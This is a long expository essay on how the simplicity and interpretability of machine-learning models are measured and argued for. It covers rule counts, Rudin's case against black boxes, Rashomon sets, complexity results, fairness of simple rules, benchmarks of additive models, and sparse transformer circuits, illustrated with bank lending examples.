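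Both reviews point out that fidelity doesn't apply to a model that is its own explanation, since there is no second model for it to match, and both suggest using predictive performance instead. This makes it hard to put inherently interpretable models and surrogates on one scale. A surrogate's 90 percent fidelity can't be directly compared with a rule list's 72 percent accuracy, because fidelity measures agreement with another model, while accuracy measures how often predictions are correct.

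Nauta and colleagues found that some researchers go further and do not measure the quality of their explanations at all, because they consider the model inherently interpretable. Against this practice, the review cites Lipton's point about unwieldy models and Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that inherently interpretable methods should meet the same standards as post-hoc ones.

This disagreement is older than either review. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, organised about 350 works, the earliest from the 1970s, when researchers built explanations into a medical diagnosis program. They describe earlier surveys of how to extract rules from complex models, and give the general goal as rules that are "highly interpretable by humans" and still reasonably accurate, which assumes that rules are a readable format. But they also describe a survey of written explanations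 generated from fuzzy rules (rules with gradual categories such as "fairly high income"). That survey assumed that people might not understand the rules on their own, which Vilone and Longo call a reasonable assumption.

### How often researchers involve users

Nauta and colleagues examined 361 papers, 312 of which introduced a new explanation method. Of these 312, 33 percent offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, while 58 percent included some quantitative evaluation and 22 percent included a user study. Only 23 percent of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 16 of the 312 papers.

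Other reviews give very different figures. According to Nauta and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada found in 2018 that only 5 percent of papers evaluated and quantified their methods, and Nunes and Jannach found that 21 percent of 190 studies published between 1990 and 2017 had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues think evaluation has become more thorough, but acknowledge that their choice of leading conferences may have raised their numbers. In their sample, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over time while the share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent, so the growth was mainly in evaluation without users.

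Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Based on its answers, 77 percent of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56 percent reported a test of whether explanations were faithful to the model being explained, and 11 percent reported a user study. *Position*, the paper reporting these results, argues that researchers should prioritise clear definitions and sound evaluation over ad-hoc new methods, but it does not call for a pause in developing methods.

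The two reviews are too different to show that user studies have become half as common since 2020. Nauta and colleagues also covered conferences on computer vision and language, and when Moshkovitz and colleagues ran their questions on one conference from each of those fields, the share with user studies was 19 to 20 percent. The language model's answers are also uncertain. The team checked 25 of them by hand and agreed with 22, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 percent. Because the 25 checks were spread across 20 questions, they are too few to estimate the model's accuracy on any single question.

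The language model also classified about half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, but only 16 percent as mainly about models other than neural networks. Most of the supposedly interpretable models must therefore have been neural networks with some interpretable part, not short rule lists or small trees. If authors can score higher on a metric by describing their model as inherently interpretable, many will do so for models that no loan officer could read.

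### How practitioners check explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Eighteen had used inherently interpretable models, nine of them exclusively and nine alongside post-hoc methods. The paper reports separately on the first nine but groups the other nine with the remaining respondents, so it gives no breakdown for all eighteen.

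The survey asked how people had evaluated the correctness of their explanations and allowed more than one answer. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| How they checked | Only interpretable models (9 people) | Everyone else (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with expert knowledge | 5 | 15 |
| Sanity checks from the field | 4 | 13 |
| User study | 3 | 4 |
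| Quantitative metric | 0 | 12 |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct | 0 | 5 |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 0 | 3 |

None of the nine used a quantitative metric. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this makes sense, because an interpretable model is faithful to itself, so its faithfulness doesn't need measuring. Some of the nine gave the same reason, while others seem to have thought the question was about whether the explanations were useful to experts. Because the question was about correctness, the survey can't show whether anyone counted rules or features to score an explanation or choose a model.

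Using a readable model did not remove the problem of evaluating explanations. Three of the nine developers said they hadn't known how to check the quality of their explanations, and three said it had been hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Both problems were somewhat more common in the larger group, where 15 of 34 people reported each.

Seven of the nine said the method had helped significantly with their goals, compared with 15 of the other 34. This is weak evidence that readable models work better. With only nine people, the difference could easily be due to chance. All nine also had at least three years of experience in machine learning, while about a quarter of the others had less. The answers are also self-reported, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Rudin, a leading advocate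 of interpretable models, co-wrote the paper.

### Why researchers measure size

The usual reason for preferring short explanations is that people can take in only so much at once. Nauta and colleagues and Dembinsky and colleagues both include conciseness among their properties for this reason. It is a sensible reason, but it supports a limit on length more than a steady preference for shorter explanations. If people can handle seven rules, it doesn't follow that three are better than five. Dembinsky and colleagues note that few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for what counts as good, so an evaluator who knows that an explanation has twelve conditions usually can't tell whether that is too many.

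Nauta and colleagues also point out that conciseness can conflict with completeness, since a shorter explanation often leaves more out. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest putting fidelity first, because a false explanation is useless however short it is, and considering parsimony only after the explanation has proved technically reliable. A bank following this advice would use size to choose between explanations that had already passed other tests, and would not include it in a total score where brevity could offset inaccuracy.

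A model's size becomes a less informative measure when developers also try to minimise it. Nauta and colleagues would like researchers to build metrics into training to produce models that are both accurate and easy to explain, and some algorithms already penalise size during training. But Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law to warn that a measure may stop being a reliable test once people optimise for it. If a bank trains its model to use as few rules as possible, a low rule count shows that the training worked, but the bank still has to check whether its loan officers understand the rules.

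Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers test whether sparser explanations, which use fewer elements, help people with a particular task before using sparsity as a stand-in for that task. Counting the papers that use a metric can't replace this test, because researchers may choose a metric for reasons unrelated to whether it works. When the survey asked the 34 users of post-hoc methods why they had picked their method, 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only 10 said it had rigorous research behind it. If researchers choose metrics in the same way, size would be popular whether or not it helped anyone, because the number of rules in a list is very easy to compute.

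## Theoretical arguments for and against rewarding simple models

Size is easy to measure, but researchers also have theoretical reasons for preferring simple models. Some favour short explanations, some favour models that people can read directly, and some are actually about accuracy.

### The case against separate explanations

Rosenfeld's doubts about surrogates come from a dilemma about post-hoc explanations, which Rudin uses to argue for readable models:

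1. An explanation either computes exactly what the black box computes or it doesn't.
2. If it does, the explanation could replace the black box.
3. If it doesn't, it is wrong in some cases, so people can't trust it.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use a model that is its own explanation.

Rudin imagines a surrogate model that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time. A tenth of its explanations are then wrong, and someone who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust any of them. A bank, for example, could partly fix this by running both models on every applicant and withholding the explanation when they disagree.

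That check would miss a surrogate that matches the original model's predictions but uses different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

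The weaker step is the claim that an accurate explanation could replace the black box. This is true of surrogates, and Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that replicates most of a black box's behaviour. But many explanations aren't models. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that its forest would have approved her with two fewer credit inquiries. If the bank runs the forest on the altered application and the forest approves it, the statement is exactly true, but nobody could use it to decide other people's applications. Rudin considers such statements insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would help may differ from person to person. This objection is that the statements tell people too little, which doesn't make them inaccurate.

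In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher questions whether an explanation must be accurate to be useful. He compares post-hoc explanations to idealised scientific models, which misrepresent their subject but still help people understand it. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but still helps explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure.

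The comparison works best for people who know where the idealisation fails. Physicists know that the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, and a bank's data team could learn where its surrogate differs from the forest. A declined applicant usually can't find this out, and she wants to know why she was declined. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions", which would at least warn her that they describe a general pattern.

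If the dilemma succeeds, it supports rewarding models that serve as their own explanation, regardless of their length. Fleisher's reply weakens the case for that reward and gives some support to rewarding brevity, because idealisations help people by leaving things out.

Rudin also argues that using fewer inputs reduces data-entry errors, a benefit separate from making the model easier to read. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If each fact has a 1 percent chance of being entered wrongly, and errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 facts contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three. This is a good reason to count inputs when people type them in by hand. But a bank could also measure the harm directly by testing the model's accuracy on forms as people actually fill them in.

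### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's advice would be expensive if readable models were much less accurate than black boxes. The main theoretical reason to expect otherwise comes from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. In symbols, their Rashomon set is

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ}

where F is a class of models, L is a model's error on the training data and θ (theta) is the margin. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls within the set.

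If many models are good, some of the simple ones may be good by chance. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, of which 1 percent are good. A random sample of 526 models would have about a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one good model. If only 0.1 percent were good, Semenova and colleagues calculate that a similar probability would require a sample of 5,156. They admit that the example is artificial, because nobody picks simple models at random. A bank, for example, picks rule lists for their form, and possibly none of the short ones are accurate.

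Another of their theorems therefore replaces the random sample with two conditions:

- Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, at a distance of at most δ (delta).
- The loss, which measures error, is smooth, so that moving a distance of δ changes it by at most K · δ, where K is a constant.

A simple model near the best model is then at most K · δ worse, so it belongs to the Rashomon set if K · δ is no larger than θ. If the set is big enough to contain several separate regions of good models, each region contains at least one simple model.

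Percentage accuracy can violate the smoothness condition, because a tiny change in a predicted probability can turn an approval into a refusal. The bank would need a smoother measure of error, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

The closeness condition is harder to reconcile with brevity. Semenova and colleagues cite a result about approximating smooth functions with piecewise constant ones, which give the same output throughout each piece. A decision tree is such a function, with one piece for each endpoint. With d features and N pieces on a fixed grid, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it takes twice as many pieces with one feature, but 1,024 times as many with ten. Real data may need far fewer pieces, but the result guarantees a close imitation only if the tree can be very large.

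Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an easier test, which is to run several very different algorithms. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, though this is only a correlation. If logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, is among those that do well, the bank already has a fairly simple model. If the bank tried only forests and neural networks, it has learned less about whether a short rule list could match them.

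### Noise, and what counts as simple

The statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many equally good models, but also believed that accurate models usually have to be complex. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that these two views generally conflict.

Her argument starts with noise, which means the features don't fully determine the outcome. For example, two borrowers with identical files may differ in whether they repay. Noise makes models perform worse on new cases, so developers have to use a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class then performs about equally well. If an even simpler class can approximate this one, it will probably contain good models too.

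This argument doesn't extend to every use of AI. Rudin considers image and language problems to be mostly free of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and she accepts that very complex neural networks dominate there. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that large language models have no known version that is interpretable by design. Without one, an evaluator couldn't use Rosenfeld's D, which compares a model with the best transparent alternative.

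Rudin also has a broader idea of simplicity than Breiman did. She thinks he had in mind linear models and the decision trees that 1980s algorithms could find. She includes trees that modern computers have optimised, as well as generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve to each feature and add the results.

Her favourable example from credit scoring comes from Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO), who told Breiman that his models performed equally well with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics. Credit analysts may find such a model readable, but it isn't short. With λ = 0.005 and seven features exempt, Rosenfeld's F would subtract ten percentage points from the score of Hoadley's smallest model.

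Even if a short and accurate model exists, a small bonus for simplicity is enough to favour it. When two models are equally accurate, any simplicity weight λ above zero ranks the shorter one higher. A large λ changes the result only when the shorter model is noticeably less accurate, and the Rashomon argument gives no reason to prefer it then. The argument therefore supports using simplicity as a tie-breaker.

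It also supports checking for a readable alternative, as D does. Rudin proposes a possible ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Neither proposal involves counting rules.

A large Rashomon set also limits what people can learn from a readable model. Two equally accurate rule lists might decline the same applicant for different reasons, or one of them might approve her. She can learn how the bank decided by reading its list, but not what causes people to default.

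### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Another argument for certain kinds of model is that computers can answer questions about them more easily. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another if answering a given question about its decisions takes less computation. They study models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output.

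The bank's five-rule list illustrates these questions. We can treat each rule's condition as a yes-or-no fact about the applicant, who had a risk score below 76 and more than four recent inquiries.

- *What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision?* One fact is enough. The bank would have approved her with a score of at least 76, or with no more than four inquiries.
- *What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision?* Two facts are enough. Anyone with a score below 76 and more than four inquiries is declined under this list, whatever the other three facts are.
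- *How many possible applicants who share certain facts would the bank approve?* Among the 16 possible combinations that include more than four inquiries, it would approve two.

A related question is whether a proposed set of facts is enough to guarantee the decision. With five facts, a person can answer all of these by hand. With 60, there are about 10^18 possible applicants, so a computer needs a method that doesn't check them one by one. Barceló and colleagues prove where such methods exist:

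| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Whether given facts guarantee the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | Hard | Easy | Even harder |
| Number of possible applicants approved | Easy | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. "Hard" means nobody knows a method that is this fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The linear models here add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

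For a decision tree, the computer can find the smallest change that reverses the decision by working upwards from the endpoints. An endpoint that gives the opposite decision needs 0 changes, and any other endpoint is ruled out. At each test, the computer keeps the lower of two numbers, the number of changes needed on the branch that the applicant's answer leads to and the number needed on the other branch plus 1 for changing her answer. The number at the top of the tree is the answer. For a linear model, the computer ranks the facts by how strongly they support the current decision and reverses the strongest ones first. Neural networks have no comparable shortcut that works in every case.

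These results partly support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They don't show whether trees or linear models are better, because trees are worse for finding the smallest sufficient set of facts and linear models are worse for counting approvals. Interpretability also depends on the details of a model, since counting becomes easy for linear models if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a scorecard that gives one or two points for each fact.

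Barceló and colleagues also find some evidence that deeper neural networks are harder to explain than shallower ones. For networks whose weights have few digits, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with six, if standard but unproven assumptions hold. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

This is weak support for counting rules. "Easy" describes how computing time grows, so it applies to a tree with 4,096 endpoints as well as to one with five. A laptop could find the smallest change for the larger tree almost immediately, while a loan officer with a printout would struggle. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing a formal notion with folk wisdom about a subjective one. They also analyse the worst case, and a particular neural network may be much easier to explain than the worst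 one of its size.

The results also suggest that a readable model may still need a separate explanation. If the applicant traces her path through the bank's list, she gets four facts: no late payments, moderate card balances, a low risk score and too many inquiries. Only the last two are needed to guarantee the refusal. Finding the smallest sufficient set in a large tree may take a lot of computation, even though every step of the tree is visible.

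Short, accurate explanations of single decisions can exist for a black box such as a neural network, but the results suggest that finding them may be too slow. This problem differs from the one in Rudin's dilemma, because a sufficient set of facts is exactly true of the model and much shorter than it, yet can't replace it.

### Occam's razor is about prediction

Rosenfeld bases R on Occam's razor and on the bias-variance trade-off, which concerns two ways of predicting badly. For numerical predictions, the standard formula is

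expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error that arises when a model is too rigid to fit the real pattern. Variance is error that arises when a model fits chance patterns in its training sample, so its predictions would change with a different sample. A list with one rule will often have high bias, and a tree with thousands of endpoints will often have high variance. With few training cases, the simpler model may predict better.

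But if it does predict better, its accuracy on new applicants will already be higher. Subtracting a further penalty for each rule punishes the longer model twice for the same fault. A penalty makes more sense during training, when a model can look accurate because it has memorised the cases. Rudin uses one at that stage, and asks the computer to minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ · size

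Rosenfeld takes his λ from this work but subtracts the penalty from the performance of a finished model. This subtraction still needs a justification based on what people can understand. Rudin offers one by citing the same limit of about seven items as Rosenfeld, but she adds that small size is useful only in some fields. Counting pixels in an image, for example, makes little sense.

The two reasons for simplicity also respond differently to more data. Semenova and colleagues use a standard result to limit how far a model's error on its training data can understate its true error. When errors count as 0 or 1, this limit holds with a probability of at least 1 − ε (epsilon):

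√[(ln M + ln(2/ε)) ÷ 2n]

M is the number of models the bank considered, and n is the number of past cases. For a million possible rule lists and ε = 0.01, the limit is 3.1 percentage points with 10,000 cases and 0.3 points with a million cases. A bank with a million past loans therefore has much less reason to worry about overfitting, but the extra data doesn't increase the number of rules its loan officers can read.

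The formula also measures simplicity by the number of candidate models, not their length. By this measure, a choice between three enormous forests is simpler than a choice between a million short lists. Rosenfeld assumes that the world is orderly enough for fairly simple rules to describe it. If he is right, short models should often predict well, but his assumption doesn't show how much accuracy a bank should give up for a shorter model.

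### Simple forms with obscure contents

Lipton's point about unwieldy trees and rule lists counts against rewarding a model just for being a tree, but it actually supports measuring size.

Lipton's other objection concerns linear models, which look simple because each feature has a single weight. He points out that they often need heavily processed features to match the accuracy of neural networks. A credit model might add up two numbers, each a complicated blend of 40 account records. Its formula fits on one line, but a loan officer who doesn't understand the blends can't say what would improve an applicant's chances. Such a model could score well on F and also count as its own explanation, so the objection applies to both kinds of reward.

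Removing features can make a model easier to misread. Lipton notes that the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age or a weak immune system. If vaccinated people are mostly old and frail, a model without those features may give vaccination a positive weight. That weight accurately describes how the model calculates, but a reader could easily conclude from it that vaccines cause flu. A model that included those features would make this mistake less likely.

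### The same model with four rules or one

A rule count also depends on which features the rules can mention. Suppose a model answers yes when an odd number of three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, are true. With rules that people can read in any order, it needs four:

1. If only A is true, answer yes.
2. If only B is true, answer yes.
3. If only C is true, answer yes.
4. If all three are true, answer yes.

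If the developer first creates a feature called "odd number true", the model needs only one rule. With λ = 0.005 and one rule exempt, Rosenfeld's R penalty falls from 0.015 to 0, although the model's answers don't change. With ten features, the original version needs 512 rules and its penalty is 2.555, more than any model's accuracy.

Even when a metric measures a model's behaviour instead of counting its rules, the score can depend on how the inputs are defined. One example is a model that predicts whether an odd number of A, B and C are true. If the inputs are A, B and C and all combinations are equally common, the interaction measure by Molnar and colleagues gives the model the worst score, 1, because no single feature has an effect of its own. If the input is "odd number true", the score is 0.

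Both of IBM's rules for the FICO data use card balances as a percentage of the borrower's limits, a feature made by dividing one amount by the other. A tree that could test only the balance and the limit separately would need many small steps to approximate this ratio. IBM's model has two rules partly because the lending industry had already found and named a useful ratio.

Rosenfeld's condition that users must understand a constructed feature as well as they understand the raw ones would probably allow the balance ratio and exclude "odd number true". But it means nobody can calculate R or F fairly from the model alone. An evaluator would first need to agree on a list of features with the users, and then compare only models that use that list. Later experiments with people suggest that familiar concepts can matter more than size.

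### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

A simple rule can treat people unfairly because of what it leaves out. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study a decision-maker who ranks applicants by their expected success. They assume that people with the same features have the same chance of success regardless of group, and that members of the disadvantaged group more often have features that predict a lower chance of success. A simple rule, in their sense, gives the same score to some people whose features differ in ways that affect their chance of success.

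Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, they prove that every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is both more efficient (it selects applicants with a higher chance of success) and more equitable (it selects more people from the disadvantaged group).

An invented example shows how one decision can improve in both respects. A bank has 400 applicants and enough money for 100 loans:

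| Credit history | Steady income | Chance of repayment | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Yes | 95% | 90 people | 10 people |
| Short | Yes | 85% | 60 people | 40 people |
| Long | No | 65% | 50 people | 50 people |
| Short | No | 30% | 20 people | 80 people |

If the bank looks only at credit history, it chooses 100 people at random from the 200 with a long one. On average, 80 of them repay and 30 are from the disadvantaged group. If it instead lends to the 100 people with a short history and a steady income, 85 repay and 40 are from the disadvantaged group.

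Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simple rules create an incentive to discriminate. Among the people with a long history, about 84 percent of the advantaged group would repay, compared with 70 percent of the disadvantaged group, because fewer people in the disadvantaged group have a steady income. A bank that ignores income could therefore make more money by favouring the advantaged group. If the bank considered income, also knowing an applicant's group would not improve its predictions.

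The theorem doesn't show that the most accurate rule is the fairest. In the example, the bank would get the most repayments, 95, by lending to everyone with both a long history and a steady income, but only 10 of those borrowers would be from the disadvantaged group. The theorem also assumes the true chances of success are known. A real bank has to estimate them, and its estimates become less reliable as it divides its past borrowers into smaller groups.

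The result is an argument against rewarding brevity, but not for black boxes. The better rule in the example uses two features, and anyone can read it. Rudin argues that possible bias is much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model. A regulator who could read the bank's original rule would see that it ignored income, and could ask the bank to add it.

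## Computer experiments on accuracy and on the metrics themselves

Theory gives reasons to expect readable models to be accurate, but a bank needs to know how much accuracy it would lose on real data by using one. Researchers can measure this without human participants by training a readable model and a black-box model on the same past cases and testing both on new ones. They can also test the metrics this way, by damaging an explanation and checking whether its score gets worse.

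### Accuracy on tables of data

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared four types of black box with simpler models on 13 public datasets. The black boxes were random forests, gradient boosting (both of which combine many decision trees), neural networks and support vector machines. The main readable model was an additive model, which adds up the readings from a separate curve for each feature. A loan officer could look at the curve for credit inquiries and see how much a sixth inquiry lowers any applicant's score.

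For yes-or-no outcomes, the study reports AUC ("area under the curve"). In lending, for example, AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen borrower who repaid higher than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The black boxes averaged 0.917, the additive model 0.900 and a plain linear model 0.883. In 1,000 pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the black boxes would rank about 83 pairs in the wrong order, the additive model 100 and the linear model 117.

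These figures are averages over the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, which cover subjects such as breast cancer, diabetes, spam and wine, but not lending. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, and a curve can't fit two values any better than a straight line can. The black-box figure is also an average over four types of model. A bank would pick the best type for its data, so its gap could be larger than 0.017.

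The 0.017 gap can look small or large depending on how it is expressed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. The new figures fit that finding, since the linear model achieves 92 percent of the black boxes' improvement over the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the additive model achieves 96 percent. But the additive model puts 20 percent more pairs in the wrong order than the black boxes do. A bank that applied Rosenfeld's D to AUC would choose the additive model if it required the black box to lead by two points, and the black box if it required a lead of one.

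Additive models also did well in a benchmark with more datasets. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 model runs to tune each method fairly. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on such data. The same group had reached a similar conclusion in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022). According to a summary at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that study compared five additive models with six common ones on twelve datasets.

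Readable models that match black boxes on some tables are enough to refute a strict trade-off, even if black boxes are more accurate on others. Rejecting a strict trade-off is therefore compatible with the average gap that Selbæk and Hammer found, and a bank still has to compare the models on its own loans.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews published comparisons of the two model types on tabular data. Neural networks had an advantage in AUC on larger datasets with more features, but the gap narrowed over time, and the review found no statistically significant effects in recent years. This doesn't prove that the two perform equally well, especially since results varied widely between papers and the reporting was inconsistent. Gradient-boosted trees may also be a better benchmark than neural networks, since *Enhancing AI Interpretability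 with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they generally do better than deep neural networks on tabular data. An additive model could therefore match a neural network and still do worse than boosted trees.

Newer black boxes could widen the gap again. Selbæk and Hammer did not test tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables. The industry analyst AIMultiple has begun to benchmark several, including TabPFN-3.5.

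### Where additive models lose accuracy

An additive model loses accuracy when features interact. If inquiries matter only for applicants with few accounts, the model's single curve for inquiries underestimates their effect for those applicants and overestimates it for everyone else. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining accuracy gap in their study to such interactions.

Developers can add curves for selected pairs of features. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, use a small neural network to draw the curve for each feature and each chosen pair, and penalise the model in training for using too many curves. The curves show everything the networks contribute, so no one has to understand the networks' weights. They report that their model predicts better than the alternatives in most of their tests on synthetic and real insurance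 data. Billa warns, though, that researchers who introduce a new model can unintentionally tilt a comparison in its favour, so this result calls for some caution.

Most of this evidence is about inherently interpretable models, and little of it is about short models. For example, Selbæk and Hammer's spam dataset has 57 features, so its additive model can have 57 curves. IBM's pair of rules for the FICO data is evidence in favour of very short models, but it covers only one dataset.

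Billa's benchmark compares small trees, additive models and several other readable methods on 216 datasets. It includes no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model, but it shows how hard it is to find the best readable one. For numerical outcomes, the methods that usually performed best were explainable boosting machines, which are additive models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a loan is repaid, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would be. A bank that finds one small tree less accurate than the forest has therefore learned little about other readable models.

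Billa also found that methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train. A comparison of accuracy leaves out this extra time, although the bank spends it only when it trains a model, not each time it reads one.

### Is an explained black box good enough?

Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions. They trained an additive model, and they also turned each post-hoc explanation of a black box into one curve per feature and made predictions from the sum of the curves. Predictions from the SHAP curves had an AUC of 0.895, almost as high as the additive model's 0.900. They therefore argue that someone who combines a black box with explanations keeps the black box's higher accuracy and loses little of what an additive model would have shown.

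However, AUC measures how well the curves predict outcomes, not how well they describe the black box. Selbæk and Hammer found that the SHAP curves reproduced about 80 percent of the variation in the black box's predictions, averaged over all 13 datasets. The other 20 percent is missing from the explanation but still affects people's scores. An additive model has no such gap, because its predictions are calculated directly from its curves.

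The averages may also make the results look better than they are, because Selbæk and Hammer removed another dataset. They did so because one explanation method's curves described one of the black boxes so badly that this case dominated the results. They disclose the removal and admit that it leaves out a clear real example of the failure their theory predicts. They also accept that the dispute with Rudin depends partly on whether people can audit and contest decisions, which a fidelity score can't measure.

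### Images and text

Small readable models can seldom replace a black box for images or text. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux contrast deep learning's enormous progress on images and text with its unclear advantage on tables in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* Zapata Gonzalez (2026) similarly writes in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* that the trade-off between performance and interpretability need not arise for tables, unlike for images or natural language.

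One reason is that a column in a table usually means something by itself. A card balance at 85 percent of the limit is a bad sign for a lender in any customer's record. A dark pixel in the corner of a scan means almost nothing without its neighbours, and a tumour can appear anywhere in the picture. An additive model with a curve for each pixel would need no separate explanation, but it would hardly work. Text poses the same problem, because the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it.

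So we can't assume that the small accuracy gaps measured on tabular data also hold for language models. Researchers who want an interpretable language model have instead tried to simplify the inside of a neural network.

### Circuit size as a score for language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has many weights, each of which is the strength of a connection. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is in use. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

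They then measured how much of the network a simple task needs:

1. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on which one opened it.
2. For each task, an algorithm switched off as many parts of the network as it could while keeping the error below a fixed level. To switch a part off, it froze the part at its average value.
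3. The parts that remained, with their connections, are the *circuit* for that task. The researchers counted its connections.
4. They combined the 20 counts into a geometric mean:

score = (E₁ × E₂ × … × E₂₀)^(1/20)

Here E₁ is the number of connections in the circuit for the first task, and a lower score is better. A geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 connections, the geometric mean is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505.

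This simplicity metric counts something different from the metrics for rule lists. A network can be far too large to read and still score well, provided each simple behaviour depends on a small part of it. The score also depends on how much error the researchers tolerate, since they could make a circuit more accurate by including more connections.

Sparse models needed circuits about 16 times smaller than dense models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron in it detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies the type from the opening mark. The model could still do the tasks when everything outside the circuits was switched off, but switching off just the circuits severely damaged its performance.

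Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also tried to understand the circuits for three simple-looking tasks by hand, spending about one working day on each. In the circuit that tracks brackets in nested lists, they found that the model averages a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong bracket, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake from a circuit is better evidence of understanding it than a low connection count.

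A small circuit can still be hard to find in the full network. The four main components for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could work out this circuit without knowing the task in advance. The main channels for counting brackets have 283 connections, and the researchers expect that circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

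### What sparse models give up

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the models worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues improved both the predictions and the circuit scores by making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights. But larger networks need more computation, and the sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At that ratio, the sparse equivalent of a model that costs $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

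Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones, and hope instead to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Even that would require progress, because they found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Readability therefore reduces the performance of language models far more than the 0.017 in AUC lost on tabular data.

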